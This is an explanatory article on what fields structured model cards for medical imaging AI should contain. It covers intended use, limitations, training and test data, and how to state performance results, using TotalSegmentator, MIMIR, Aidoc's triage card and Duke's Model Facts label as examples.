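# Structured model cards for clinical AI: which fields a medical imaging model's record should contain

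## What a model record is and where the model card came from

A model card is a short document that developers release with a trained machine-learning model. It describes what the model does, which data they used to build and test it, how well it performed, and where it should not be used. A model record holds the same information as named fields with defined values, so that software can check and search it. Medical imaging needs such documents because hospitals and research groups now share trained models freely online. The download is mostly a large file of numbers, and users can't tell from it which scans the model suits.

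Take a radiology department that has downloaded TotalSegmentator, a free model from University Hospital Basel. The model performs segmentation on computed tomography (CT) scans, which means that it assigns each point of the image to a structure, here one of 104 organs, bones, muscles and vessels, or to the background. The department wants spleen volumes from a few hundred abdominal scans. Before running anything, its staff need to know:

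- Does the model accept only CT, or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) as well?
- How thin do the slices have to be?
- Does it matter whether the patient received a contrast agent, a substance that makes vessels and tissues stand out?
- Which number in the output file means "spleen"?
- On whose scans did the developers train and test it, and how close did its outlines come to an expert's?
- Do the licence and the regulatory status allow use in patient care?
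- Which version is this, and which paper describes it?

*TotalSegmentator* (Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues, 2025), a record in the Radiological Society of North America's ATLAS catalogue, lists the input as whole-body CT at 1.5 mm or 3 mm resolution in every direction. It also reports that the study data contained too many men, that the model sometimes misses small parts of the colon or mixes up neighbouring ribs and vertebrae, and that it is a research tool with no reported regulatory clearance. No field mentions contrast agents. A user of 3D Slicer, an open-source program for viewing medical images, asked about them on the program's forum, in a thread called *What modalities and protocols TotalSegmentator works with?* Someone replied that the training images came from many protocols, with and without contrast, so the model should generally work, and that it was probably best to try it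 on one's own images. That is good advice for a department with time to spare, but it takes a lot of work to settle something the developers already knew.

### What a scan contains

A CT scanner rotates a narrow X-ray beam around the patient, and a computer turns the signals into cross-sectional slices and stacks them into a three-dimensional image (NIBIB, *Computed Tomography*, US National Institutes of Health fact sheet, 2022). MRI also produces slices, but it uses strong magnetic fields and radio waves instead of X-rays. CT and MRI are two modalities, or types of imaging. A voxel is the smallest element of a three-dimensional image, like a pixel in a photograph.

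Each CT voxel holds a number on the Hounsfield scale, which measures how strongly the tissue weakens X-rays. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, a white paper from a 2016 meeting, lists the scale's fixed points as 0 for water and −1000 for air. Almost no other kind of medical imaging has a standard grey scale, so the same number can mean different things in two MRI scans.

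Slice thickness is the depth of tissue, in millimetres, that the scanner averages into one cross-section. If slices lie without gaps or overlap, a structure 30 mm tall appears on twenty 1.5 mm slices but only six 5 mm slices. According to the Merck Manuals, contrast agents enter the body through a vein, the mouth or the anus, depending on the test and the body part.

Hospitals store all this in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. A DICOM file contains the image and a header with details of the patient, the device and the scanning protocol. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), part of the standard, defines a header entry for "Nominal slice thickness, in mm" and a separate one for the distance between slices. Software can therefore read the hospital's value for the comparison as a number if the header contains it, but whether it can read the model's value the same way depends on the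 model's documentation.

The usual measure of a segmentation is the Dice score, which compares two outlines of the same structure. If *A* is the set of voxels that the model marks as spleen and *B* the set that an expert marks, then

Dice = 2 × |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|),

that is, twice the number of shared voxels divided by the total in both sets. If each side marks 100,000 voxels and they agree on 80,000, the score is 0.8. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines with no overlap score 0.

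### The 2019 model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, for machine learning in general rather than for medicine. They presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019, which is why people usually date it to that year. They objected that developers released models with little or no account of where the models failed. Commercial face recognition systems, for instance, made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and this became known only after the systems were in use and the people they failed had complained.

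Their remedy was a document of one to two pages with nine sections. They filled in two examples, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What the developer supplies | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, model type, licence, paper, contact | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
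| Intended Use | Intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses | Cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Conditions that may change performance, and which of them the developer tested | Tested: age, gender. Untested: race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting, humidity |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
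| Evaluation Data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training Data | The same detail where possible | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
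| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns | No data on race or skin type; a better test set would include camera details |

Mitchell and colleagues cared most about breaking down results by group. They wanted figures for each group separately and for combinations, such as older men, because an average can look fine while one group fares badly. In their example, when a smile detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for any other group. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole than among women. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. They borrowed the idea of reporting by group from medicine, citing a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration rule that clinical trials report results by age, race and gender.

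The scheme has three kinds of factor: groups of people, instrumentation (the equipment that captured the input) and environment (the conditions in which the model runs, such as poor light or humid air). Under instrumentation, Mitchell and colleagues list a camera's hardware and software, lens, aperture, shutter speed and light sensitivity. They had photographs in mind and don't mention scanners, but a CT scanner is also an instrument with settings. The 2016 white paper has a matching list of what changes a voxel's appearance in medical images: acquisition parameters, the vendor or machine, and the methods of reconstruction, noise reduction and smoothing. Slice thickness and modality therefore belong under instrumentation in the model card. Contrast agents fit less neatly because they go into the patient, but they are part of the scanning protocol, so instrumentation is the closest heading.

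Developers following the scheme list the factors that could foreseeably matter, then the factors they actually tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. For a hospital, "Slice thickness matters and we tested only 1.5 mm" is much more useful than "1.5 mm" alone. In practice, equipment factors can easily go untested. The smile detector's card lists camera and lens type as relevant, but the developers didn't test them because no public dataset of smiles recorded them. Such factors are easier to track in medical images, since the DICOM header has room for many of the equipment settings.

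The second example, a model that scores how toxic a written comment is, gives a reason to date and number the cards. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. A card for version 1 would mislead a user of version 5, but it would be worse to rely on version 5's card while using version 1.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the limits of model cards. They allowed companies to withhold proprietary details, and accepted that a full account of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". They wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing to be used alongside cards. A hospital that reads a card is still relying on the developer's own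 account, even when that account is organised into named fields.

### Datasheets for the data

Shortly before the model card, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar record for datasets. It took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions in a datasheet fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. According to the model card paper, which Timnit Gebru also worked on, a datasheet describes the data that went into a model, while a model card describes the trained model.

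Datasheets and model cards both cover the scanner. One datasheet question is about how the data were collected, and its first example is "hardware apparatus or sensor." A datasheet for a set of CT scans would give the range of slice thicknesses in the collection, while the model card would give the Dice score at each thickness. A hospital needs the Dice scores, and the range of thicknesses helps it judge whether to believe them.

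ATLAS has one schema (a formal list of fields) for models and another for datasets. *TotalSegmentator training dataset* (Wasserthal, Breit and Meyer, 2025) is a separate record of the scans used to train the TotalSegmentator model. Its field for missing information lists the counts of sites, patients and exams as missing, so readers can tell that someone looked for them, which a blank field would not show.

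Gebru and colleagues would have had doubts about a record made only of fields. They worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process, because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on their work and perhaps change it. Their objection is strong for items such as a model's limitations, which take thought to describe and which a drop-down menu would probably make less informative. It hardly applies to items such as whether a scan was a CT, where reflection adds little.

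### From free text to fields

Most model cards today are free text with a little structure. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a card is a text file that starts with a block of metadata, followed by prose. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the site uses the metadata to let users filter models by licence, training dataset or task. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards on 67% of the site's models, or about 1.25 million cards, with a median length of about 238 words. That is well short of the one to two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

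Model cards written in prose also label the same information in different ways. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names across the model documentation it examined. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Even the licence, one of the simplest items on a card, appeared under eight. These differences matter little to a person reading one card, but they make it hard for a program to compare several hundred. The Model Card Toolkit, an early step towards a fixed structure, is a software library that generates a card's content from a predefined schema (*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, 2026).

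The difference is easiest to see where the same fact exists in both forms. MONAI, an open-source project for medical imaging AI, trained its own model on the TotalSegmentator data. The free-text card is NVIDIA's *monai_wholebody_ct_segmentation*, and it describes the output as 105 channels, with label 0 for the background and "label 1-105" for the 104 structures. The numbers do not add up, since 1 to 105 makes 105 labels. The spleen's number is not there either; for the order of the structures the card refers readers to another page. The structured version, MONAI's *Whole Body CT Segmentation*, gives every value its own entry:

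```
"0": "background",
"1": "spleen",
"2": "kidney_right",
```

and so on up to 104, the urinary bladder. The department with the spleen project could read the answer off in a second, and a program could do the same without anyone looking.

The prose card does better on slice thickness, which the hospital needs to know and the structured record omits. NVIDIA explains in the card that the download contains two models, one trained on scans at 1.5 mm and a lighter one at 3.0 mm for computers with less memory. MONAI's record has fields for modality ("CT"), mean Dice score (0.8) and intended use ("not to be used for diagnostic purposes"), but none for slice thickness or contrast. Anyone searching such records for a model suited to 3 mm scans would miss this one. Adding a field such as `"slice_thickness_mm": [1.5, 3.0]` would fix that, and software could then compare it with the slice thickness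 in the DICOM header.

Imaging platforms have begun to fill such gaps. *MHub.ai* (Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with 30 imaging models that extends the 2019 card with descriptions of input and output data, supported modalities, the use of contrast-enhanced images in training, a recommended maximum slice thickness, the licence, links to the source code and publication, and example images. The 2019 card already had prompts for the licence and paper under Model Details. The real additions are the items about the scan itself, which Mitchell and colleagues had left to developers' discretion under "Factors". Because the modality and the segmented organs have their own fields, users can search for every CT model that outlines a given organ before downloading any.

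## Intended use, intended users, exclusions and limitations

Fields for modality and organ let a user find every model that outlines the spleen on CT, but they don't show how the developers intended the outline to be used. The same spleen volume could go into a research spreadsheet, a radiologist's report or a rule for deciding which patient sees a specialist first. A mistake is much more serious in the last case than in the first.

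IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from a forum of national device regulators, lists what an intended-use statement should contain: the medical purpose, the disease or condition, the patients, the users, the setting, any contraindications (circumstances that rule the device out) and the software's function. Function covers the inputs, the outputs and how both fit into the clinical workflow. IMDRF also supplies a sample paragraph with blanks. Filled in for an imaginary spleen product, it might read:

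> This software is for monitoring spleen size in adults with chronic liver disease. Radiologists use it in hospital imaging departments. It should not be used after an abdominal injury. It outlines the spleen on an abdominal CT scan and calculates the spleen's volume in millilitres. The radiologist corrects the outline if necessary, then decides whether the volume goes in the report.

The last sentence fixes the degree of automation, for which IMDRF has four levels:

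- Non-autonomous: a user considers the output before deciding anything.
- Supervised: the output takes effect without approval, but a user is watching and can stop it.
- Conditionally autonomous: only some outputs take effect unseen, as when software files normal scans itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
- Autonomous: the output takes effect with no user involved.

The model file could be the same in all four cases, but IMDRF treats identical products with different contexts of use as distinct devices, so the record has to state the context. It should also state when in the patient's care the output arrives. IMDRF puts triage (sorting patients by urgency) early, segmentation for diagnosis or planning midway, and a second check on a diagnosis late, though the steps before and after the output matter more than the label.

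*Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software as a medical device* (2023), from the UK regulator MHRA, gives a worked example of how much detail a statement of intended use needs. An imaginary manufacturer offers software for "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes", specifically damage to the retina. The software was trained only on data from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. In the MHRA's rewritten statement, trained optometrists use the software to help identify stage 1 retinopathy in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes, on a named make of scanner running one of two software versions. The statement also includes minimum performance figures. It is still incomplete by the MHRA's own standard because it omits the setting and a contraindication for type 1 diabetes, both of which the MHRA wanted included.

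If a manufacturer doesn't specify the patient population, the MHRA assumes the largest one possible and expects evidence for all of it.

### Clinical purpose and "indications for use"

A clinical purpose is what the user wants to do, such as moving urgent scans up the queue. "Indications for use" is a narrower regulatory term. For the MHRA, it means the clinical condition that the device diagnoses, monitors or treats, while the intended purpose describes the device's effect. DiMe's *Quick Guide on Intended Use and Indication for Use for Digital Health Products* gives the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) slightly different definitions: intended use is the device's general purpose, including its indications, and indications are the disease or condition together with the patient population.

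An indication also carries a claim about evidence. In FDA's *Device Labeling Guidance #G91-1 (Blue Book Memo)* (1991), the indications identify a population in which valid scientific evidence has shown clinically significant results without unreasonable risk. A free research model can have a perfectly clear purpose and no indication in this sense. A record that puts both in one field makes it hard to tell whether anyone has shown that patients benefit. (The legal duty to state an intended use comes up in the section on regulators.)

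### Duke's Model Facts label

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that a Duke University team built to predict, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The model performed well on past data, at other hospitals and in live use. The team had agreed to use it to prompt earlier conversations about goals of care and palliative care, but someone later asked whether it could also select patients for intensive care.

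*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital Mortality of Adults at Time of Admission* reports that the Duke model's fact sheet rules out using it to prioritise intensive-care admissions or limit care. A low predicted risk might reflect life-saving treatment later in the stay, which a clinician could not have learned from accuracy figures. The team recognised this danger after some thought, recalling a 2015 study of a pneumonia model that had rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients did better because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld the treatment that kept them alive.

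The Model Facts label grew out of that episode. It is a one-page sheet for the clinicians who act on a model's output. The current template, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts*, has 14 fields on use and warnings. Duke spells out only "General use" and leaves the rest largely to the field names:

| Section | Field | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Uses and directions | Intervention prompted by model output | What the clinician does in response |
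| | Benefits | What the patient or hospital gains |
| | Target population and use case | Which patients, for which decision |
| | Intended user of model | Who acts on the output |
| | General use | Whether the model informs, augments or replaces clinical judgment |
| | Appropriate decision support | Decisions that the output may support |
| | Before using this model | Checks or training to complete first |
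| | Safety and efficacy evaluation | Tests of safety and benefit |
| Warnings | Risks | What can go wrong |
| | Inappropriate settings | Places where nobody should use the model |
| | Clinical rationale | What the clinician can learn about the reasons for an output |
| | Inappropriate decision support | Decisions that the output must not drive |
| | Generalizability | Where the results may not hold |
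| | Discontinue use if | Conditions for switching the model off |

Sendak and colleagues filled in an early version of a model card for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They warned clinicians not to use the model outside the settings where the team had evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. They also warned against letting it assign treatment automatically.

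The most unusual field on Duke's label is "Discontinue use if", which has no equivalent on CHAI's card. For a segmentation model, the entry might be "radiologists corrected more than one outline in ten last month". Duke's label is also specific to one hospital, so another hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with its own results. Sendak and colleagues had not tested the design and did not want anyone to adopt it immediately.

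### The CHAI card and Aidoc's answers

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of US health systems and technology companies, published a draft Applied Model Card in November 2024, with instructions for most fields (CHAI, 2024). The completed example, CHAI's *Applied Model Card* (2024), covers BriefCase-Triage, a product from the imaging company Aidoc that alerts specialists to suspected bleeding inside the skull on head CT. A revised version, Aidoc's *Applied Model Card*, changes Aidoc's answers.

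| Field | CHAI's instruction | Aidoc, November 2024 | Aidoc, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and workflow | Inform, augment or replace clinical management; human oversight; diseases | Analysis of non-enhanced head CT in adults | Triage, by flagging suspected bleeding |
| Primary intended users | Users and the expertise they need; criteria for including or excluding patients | Appropriately trained specialists | Six named specialties, including emergency physicians and radiologists |
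| How to use | None | Alerts with preview images, not for diagnosis | Same |
| Targeted patient population | None | 18 and over, with non-contrast head CT | 18 and over |
| Cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases | Tasks, situations and patients to avoid; all known risks | Only triage, only trained specialists | Same, plus a pointer to the user guide |
| Known risks and limitations | None | Extra reading time after false alarms, misses or outages | Clinicians must view the full images; pointers to the user guide, label and tutorials |
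| Known biases or ethical considerations | Same wording as for out-of-scope uses | None | None |
| Clinical risk level | A link to IMDRF's risk framework | Low | Low; class II in the US, IIa in the EU |

The revision fixed the first two answers. The 2024 intended use reads like an indication and mentions neither bleeding nor triage. A hospital can now check its staff against a list of specialties. But the entry on risks got worse, because Aidoc removed the only risks it had named.

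The risks listed on Aidoc's model card were incomplete because they all concerned radiologists' time. A more serious risk is that the software misses a bleed and the patient's scan waits its normal turn, especially if staff have learned to take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Aidoc could have described this risk using a result further down the same card. In a test on 220 scans, the software caught 96.15% of those with bleeding, which is consistent with 4 misses in 104.

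"None" is also the wrong answer on bias, because the race of Aidoc's test patients was unavailable. Aidoc found no significant difference by age, gender or location. A short, accurate entry would be "No significant difference found by age, gender or location; race not tested."

The most useful limits on the card are under "Output/Input data type", where few people would look for them. Aidoc accepts head or neck CT without a contrast agent, from a scanner with at least 64 slices, at a slice thickness of 0.625 to 5.0 mm, in patients aged 18 or over. It excludes scans with motion artefacts, severe metal artefacts or an inadequate field of view. It also excludes "suboptimal bolus timing", which looks like a leftover from another product's card, since a bolus is an injection of contrast agent and these scans have none.

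CHAI is partly to blame because it wrote no separate instruction for risks and limitations, and its instruction for biases repeats the one for out-of-scope uses without mentioning bias. It did label the example, Aidoc's card, as still under review. Two years later, CHAI still describes the template as a draft release on its *Applied Model Card* page and offers Aidoc's card as the completed example.

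A short summary elsewhere can leave out the limits in a carefully worded intended-use statement. The Royal College of Radiologists' UK entry for the product, *Aidoc ICH*, gives the intended use as triage on "all non-contrast head CT exams". Its version field is blank. It also states no age limit, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the software suits children.

### Intended, out-of-scope and excluded

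Both templates mix uses that nobody designed or tested the model for with uses that the developer rules out. The ATLAS catalogue separates them, using the ROADMAP vocabulary described in a later section. The first are out-of-scope uses and the second are excluded uses. Intended uses are those for which the developer offers the model.

The FDA's 1991 memo makes a similar distinction for patients. If evidence is missing for a group such as pregnant women, the label should state that safety and effectiveness in that group "have not been established". A contraindication is for cases where the risk clearly outweighs any benefit. Duke's warnings fall into the same two groups. The sepsis model is out of scope in intensive care until someone evaluates it there. Using the mortality model to ration intensive care is excluded because of what the model learned to predict, so more test data of the same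 kind would not change that.

The split applies to users too. In another MHRA example, a manufacturer offers software that helps general practitioners spot gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. The test images came from specialist radiographers at a single centre, and no general practitioner had tried the software. An accurate record would have listed specialists as intended users and general practitioners as out of scope, at least for now. It might also have excluded patients scanning themselves at home. The manufacturer had to run a new study and narrow the age range, and authorisation came two years late.

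### The MIMIR record

Langner, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2022), in *MIMIR (Medical Inference on MRI with Image-based Regression)*, describe a model that estimates 72 measurements from a body MRI scan, including organ volumes and body composition. They built it for UK Biobank, a large British research study that scans volunteers. Its ATLAS record fills the three categories like this:

| | Intended | Out-of-scope | Excluded |
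|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Measurement estimation | Detection and diagnosis | Exam protocol selection |
| User | Researcher | (no entry) | (no entry) |

The record clearly puts estimating a patient's liver volume within scope and diagnosing liver disease from that volume out of scope. The reason, given in the limitations field, is that the model has limited ability to diagnose conditions such as type 2 diabetes. However, the record also includes the code for type 2 diabetes from SNOMED, a coded list of clinical terms, so a search for diabetes models could return this one even though its developers don't recommend it for diagnosing diabetes.

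The card excludes using MIMIR to choose the scanning protocol, which is puzzling because MIMIR needs a finished scan and such use seems unlikely. The realistic danger is that a doctor bases treatment on a measurement. The warning against clinical decision-making is in a free-text field called "Recommendation", so software that reads only the "Excluded" entry would miss it. The user entries have the same gap, since they list clinicians as neither out-of-scope nor excluded.

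Two other fields could mislead a reader who knows the regulators' terms. "Indications for use" lists the 72 measurements and the scan type but no disease to diagnose or treat. "Degree of automation" describes a fully automated pipeline, in which nobody has to draw outlines by hand. IMDRF asks whether a person reviews the result before it affects a patient, and a fully automated pipeline can still be non-autonomous in that sense. ATLAS has a field for the point in the workflow, but MIMIR's record lacks it. The record for a bleeding detector, RSNA's *Semi-supervised Learning for Generalizable Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Segmentation* (2024), lists triage and decision support there.

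MIMIR's record is much stronger on the scan itself. The input is a neck-to-knee scan at 1.5 tesla (the strength of the magnet), made with a two-point Dixon protocol, which separates the signals of water and fat. Performance probably won't carry over to other protocols, devices or populations, and a new task may require retraining on data from hundreds of people. The model has 72 outputs, and some limits apply only to particular ones, so one general statement about accuracy would be nearly useless. Kidney volumes, for example, are less accurate than those from slice-by-slice segmentation because the model flattens the scan into two-dimensional projections. Other protocols may measure liver fat better.

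### Limitations a reader can check

A hospital could only partly apply MIMIR's limits. It can compare its magnet strength, body coverage and protocol with the record, but not its "device type" or "demographics", because the record gives neither the scanner model nor the participants' ages.

"May not generalise" is true of every model ever trained. To turn it into something useful, the developer has to name the property that might differ, give the values that the tests covered, and make clear whether the model failed beyond them or nobody tried. The reader also needs to know where to find the matching value:

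| Vague limitation | Checkable version | Where the reader looks |
|---|---|---|
| May not generalise to other protocols | Developed for 1.5-tesla, neck-to-knee, two-point Dixon MRI; other protocols may require retraining | DICOM header and scan protocol |
| Suitable for patients with diabetes | Type 2 diabetes, ages 40 to 70; not for type 1 | Patient's medical record |
| Results depend on image quality | Not for scans with motion or severe metal artefacts | The image |
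| Accuracy may vary | Kidney volumes have larger errors than slice-by-slice segmentation | The list of outputs |

Software can at least partly check the first row before the model runs, and could reject a scan that doesn't fit. Checking the third row requires a person or another program to look at the image. Some limitations only show up after the model runs. For instance, users can't tell from the scan when TotalSegmentator will miss part of the colon, so the useful entry is an instruction to check the colon outline before using its volume.

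The developer usually has to write the entries on limitations, because papers often state a limitation without giving the relevant numbers alongside it. Software that extracts limitations from a paper may also produce a different list on each run, a problem covered in the section on schemas.

### Limitations as legal protection

A sceptic would say that the limitations field exists to protect developers, and that a warning covering everything protects them best. Aidoc's revised entry fits this complaint, because it reminds clinicians that they are responsible for viewing the full images but lists no specific risk. Developers' motives can't be inferred from a card, though, and Aidoc may have moved its risks to the user guide simply to keep the regulated wording in one place.

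A 1991 FDA memo told reviewers that device labels should avoid disclaimers about safety and effectiveness, and could instead give an objective account of clinical experience with the device. It said contraindications should list known hazards, not theoretical ones, with "None known" if there are none. A warning needs reasonable evidence linking the device to a serious hazard, but not proof that the device caused it. The memo is not binding and concerns regulated devices, so a university group sharing a free model is under no pressure to follow it, but applying its tests would improve most limitations sections.

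Disclaimers may not change what users do. At an MHRA workshop in February 2026, delegates from industry, medicine and regulation concluded that simple disclaimers offer too little protection against use beyond the intended purpose, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. They wanted manufacturers to build technical barriers into the product. The report is not MHRA policy, and the delegates were discussing language models, but such barriers are also easy to apply in imaging, where software can compare a scan's header with the model's record and stop if they don't match.

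If a developer is vague about a regulated product, the MHRA interprets the gaps broadly and asks for more evidence. Developers of free research models face no such demand and can easily write "for research use only", so the design of the record has to prompt them for details. It can put disclaimers in a separate legal field and require every limitation to include a value, its evidence and a status (failed, untested or ruled out). "None known" should come with a list of what the developer looked for. A template for mental-health AI, *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, has a similar rule that if a product has no research basis, the label should state that explicitly.

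The entries also need updating while the model is in use. CHAI (2024) recommends that developers reissue the card when the model's uses change or a new risk appears, and that hospitals ask for an updated card every year.

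## Training data, test data and performance

A limit such as "ages 40 to 70" is only useful if the developer tested the model on enough people in that range. Readers can check this in the data fields, which should describe the training set (the scans the model learned from) separately from the test set (the scans the developer used to measure its performance). A model may do badly on a group missing from its training set, but the developer can only measure its performance on that group if the test set includes it.

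The fields below draw on the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices and on the recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024). Before the recommendations were published, 194 people from 25 countries voted on drafts.

| Field | What to enter | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Source and dates | Routine records, trial or public dataset; first and last scan dates | Whether equipment or practice has changed since |
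| Inclusion rules | Which patients and scans qualified, and how many dropped out | Whether one's own patients would have qualified |
| Counts | Patients, exams and images, separately | How far to trust the results |
| Sites | Number, type and country | Whether the hospitals resemble one's own |
| Scanners | Makers and models, with the share of scans from each | Whether to run a local test first |
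| Demographics | Age, sex, race or ethnicity, and the share unknown | Which groups to watch for errors |
| Prevalence | Share of patients with the disease, by subtype and severity | What a positive result will mean locally |
| Reference standard | Who or what determined the right answer | What "correct" means in the results |
| Split | Which patients served for training, tuning and testing | Whether the test was independent |

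The dates of the data matter. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography model in the UK. They used data from 2016 to set its threshold, the score above which it flags a scan. When they ran it in the background at two London screening services in 2023, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the team had to reset the threshold.

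The scanner field needs to name the specific machine as well as its maker, because a model can flag different shares of patients on two machines from the same maker. In the same team's older images, the model flagged 10.9% of women scanned on one Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an earlier one.

### Counting patients and images

One patient can contribute many images. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, holds 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, according to *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement*. That averages more than three images per patient, and images of the same chest tend to look alike.

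When a dataset contains several images per patient, splitting it by image can put one X-ray of a patient in the training set and another in the test set, which makes the test too easy. Even if no patient appears in both sets, counting images instead of patients makes the results look more certain than they are.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) showed in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that treating every image as independent can make chance differences between groups look statistically significant. They shuffled race labels at random among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance, then tested for differences in the false positive rate (the share of images without a finding that the model flags). A test at the usual 5% level should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. It did so when they treated each patient as one unit,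 but it found one 52% of the time when they treated every image as independent.

### Who determined the right answer

The reference standard is whatever the developer treated as the truth, such as a biopsy, a later scan, a radiologist's opinion or an expert's outline. The choice of standard can greatly change a result. Kelly and colleagues reported a sensitivity (the share of cancers that the model catches) of 54.1% when they counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months, and 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time. The first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7% on the 39-month standard. Someone comparing two models whose records gave only "91%" and "54%" could easily pick the worse one.

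*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (Woo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 92.7% for a model that classifies small patches of mammograms as normal or abnormal. "Abnormal" means that a radiologist had marked the region for follow-up. The test set contained 6,142 abnormal patches but only 175 patches of confirmed cancer, so the sensitivity mostly measures agreement with radiologists.

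When clinicians supply the reference standard, the FDA asks how many took part, what their qualifications were, whether they worked independently and how much they disagreed. These questions also apply to a spleen outline, because a Dice score of 0.95 against one person's outline means less if a second expert would have drawn the edge elsewhere.

### Internal and external tests

Developers usually split their patients into a training set, a tuning set for choosing settings such as the threshold, and a test set that they don't use until the end. Woo and colleagues call the tuning set the "validation" set, as machine-learning researchers often do, but the FDA uses "validation" for the final test. Because this can confuse readers, a record should use "tuning" and "test" instead of "validation".

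An internal test set comes from the same hospitals as the training data, and an external one comes from elsewhere. Developers often test only internally, as *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* points out, and this can overstate a model's performance. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* describes a model for distinguishing drug-resistant from drug-sensitive tuberculosis. Its performance is reported as AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive scan higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The model's AUROC was 79% on X-rays from countries in its training data and 65% on X-rays from a country outside it. The same type of network could also identify which country an X-ray came from, so the model had probably learned local features of the images as well as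 signs of the disease.

The two results therefore need separate entries, and an average of 79% and 65% would describe neither situation. Pooling several hospitals causes a similar problem. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the patients of all their hospitals, 40 of 117 chest X-ray models showed a significant difference in AUROC between race groups. No model showed a significant difference within either of the two hospitals that had recorded race. The hospitals had different mixes of patients, so some of the apparent race difference was probably a difference between hospitals.

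It's also getting harder to know whether a test set is new to the model. Many imaging models build on an encoder, a network that someone else has trained to turn images into numbers. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the published list of images behind one encoder, RAD-DINO, and found that it included 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images. Their main results held without that encoder, but few users would think to check. The split field should name the encoder's training data as well as the developer's own.

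The FDA generally wants test data from sites that played no part in development, and suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate.

### Stating a result

To use a performance result, a hospital needs to know the metric, threshold, test set, subgroup and confidence interval. "90% accurate" omits most of these. The metric needs an exact name because *Metrics for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gonzales, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) defines 207 of them. The threshold matters because lowering it catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

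The interval shows how much the result could owe to luck. Suppose that a test set contains 50 women with cancer in some subgroup, say women with very dense breasts, and the model finds 45 of the cancers. Sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%. The Wilson interval, one of several standard methods for proportions, has the limits

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed proportion, *n* the number of patients and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, this comes to (0.938 ± 0.092)/1.077, or about 79% to 96%. So the data fit a model that misses one cancer in five about as well as one that misses one in 25. With 450 of 500 cancers found, the interval would shrink to 87% to 92%.

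Counting images instead of patients would make the confidence interval misleadingly narrow. If each of the 50 women had two images and the model always gave both the same result, a developer could report 90 of 100, with an interval of 83% to 94%, without testing any more patients.

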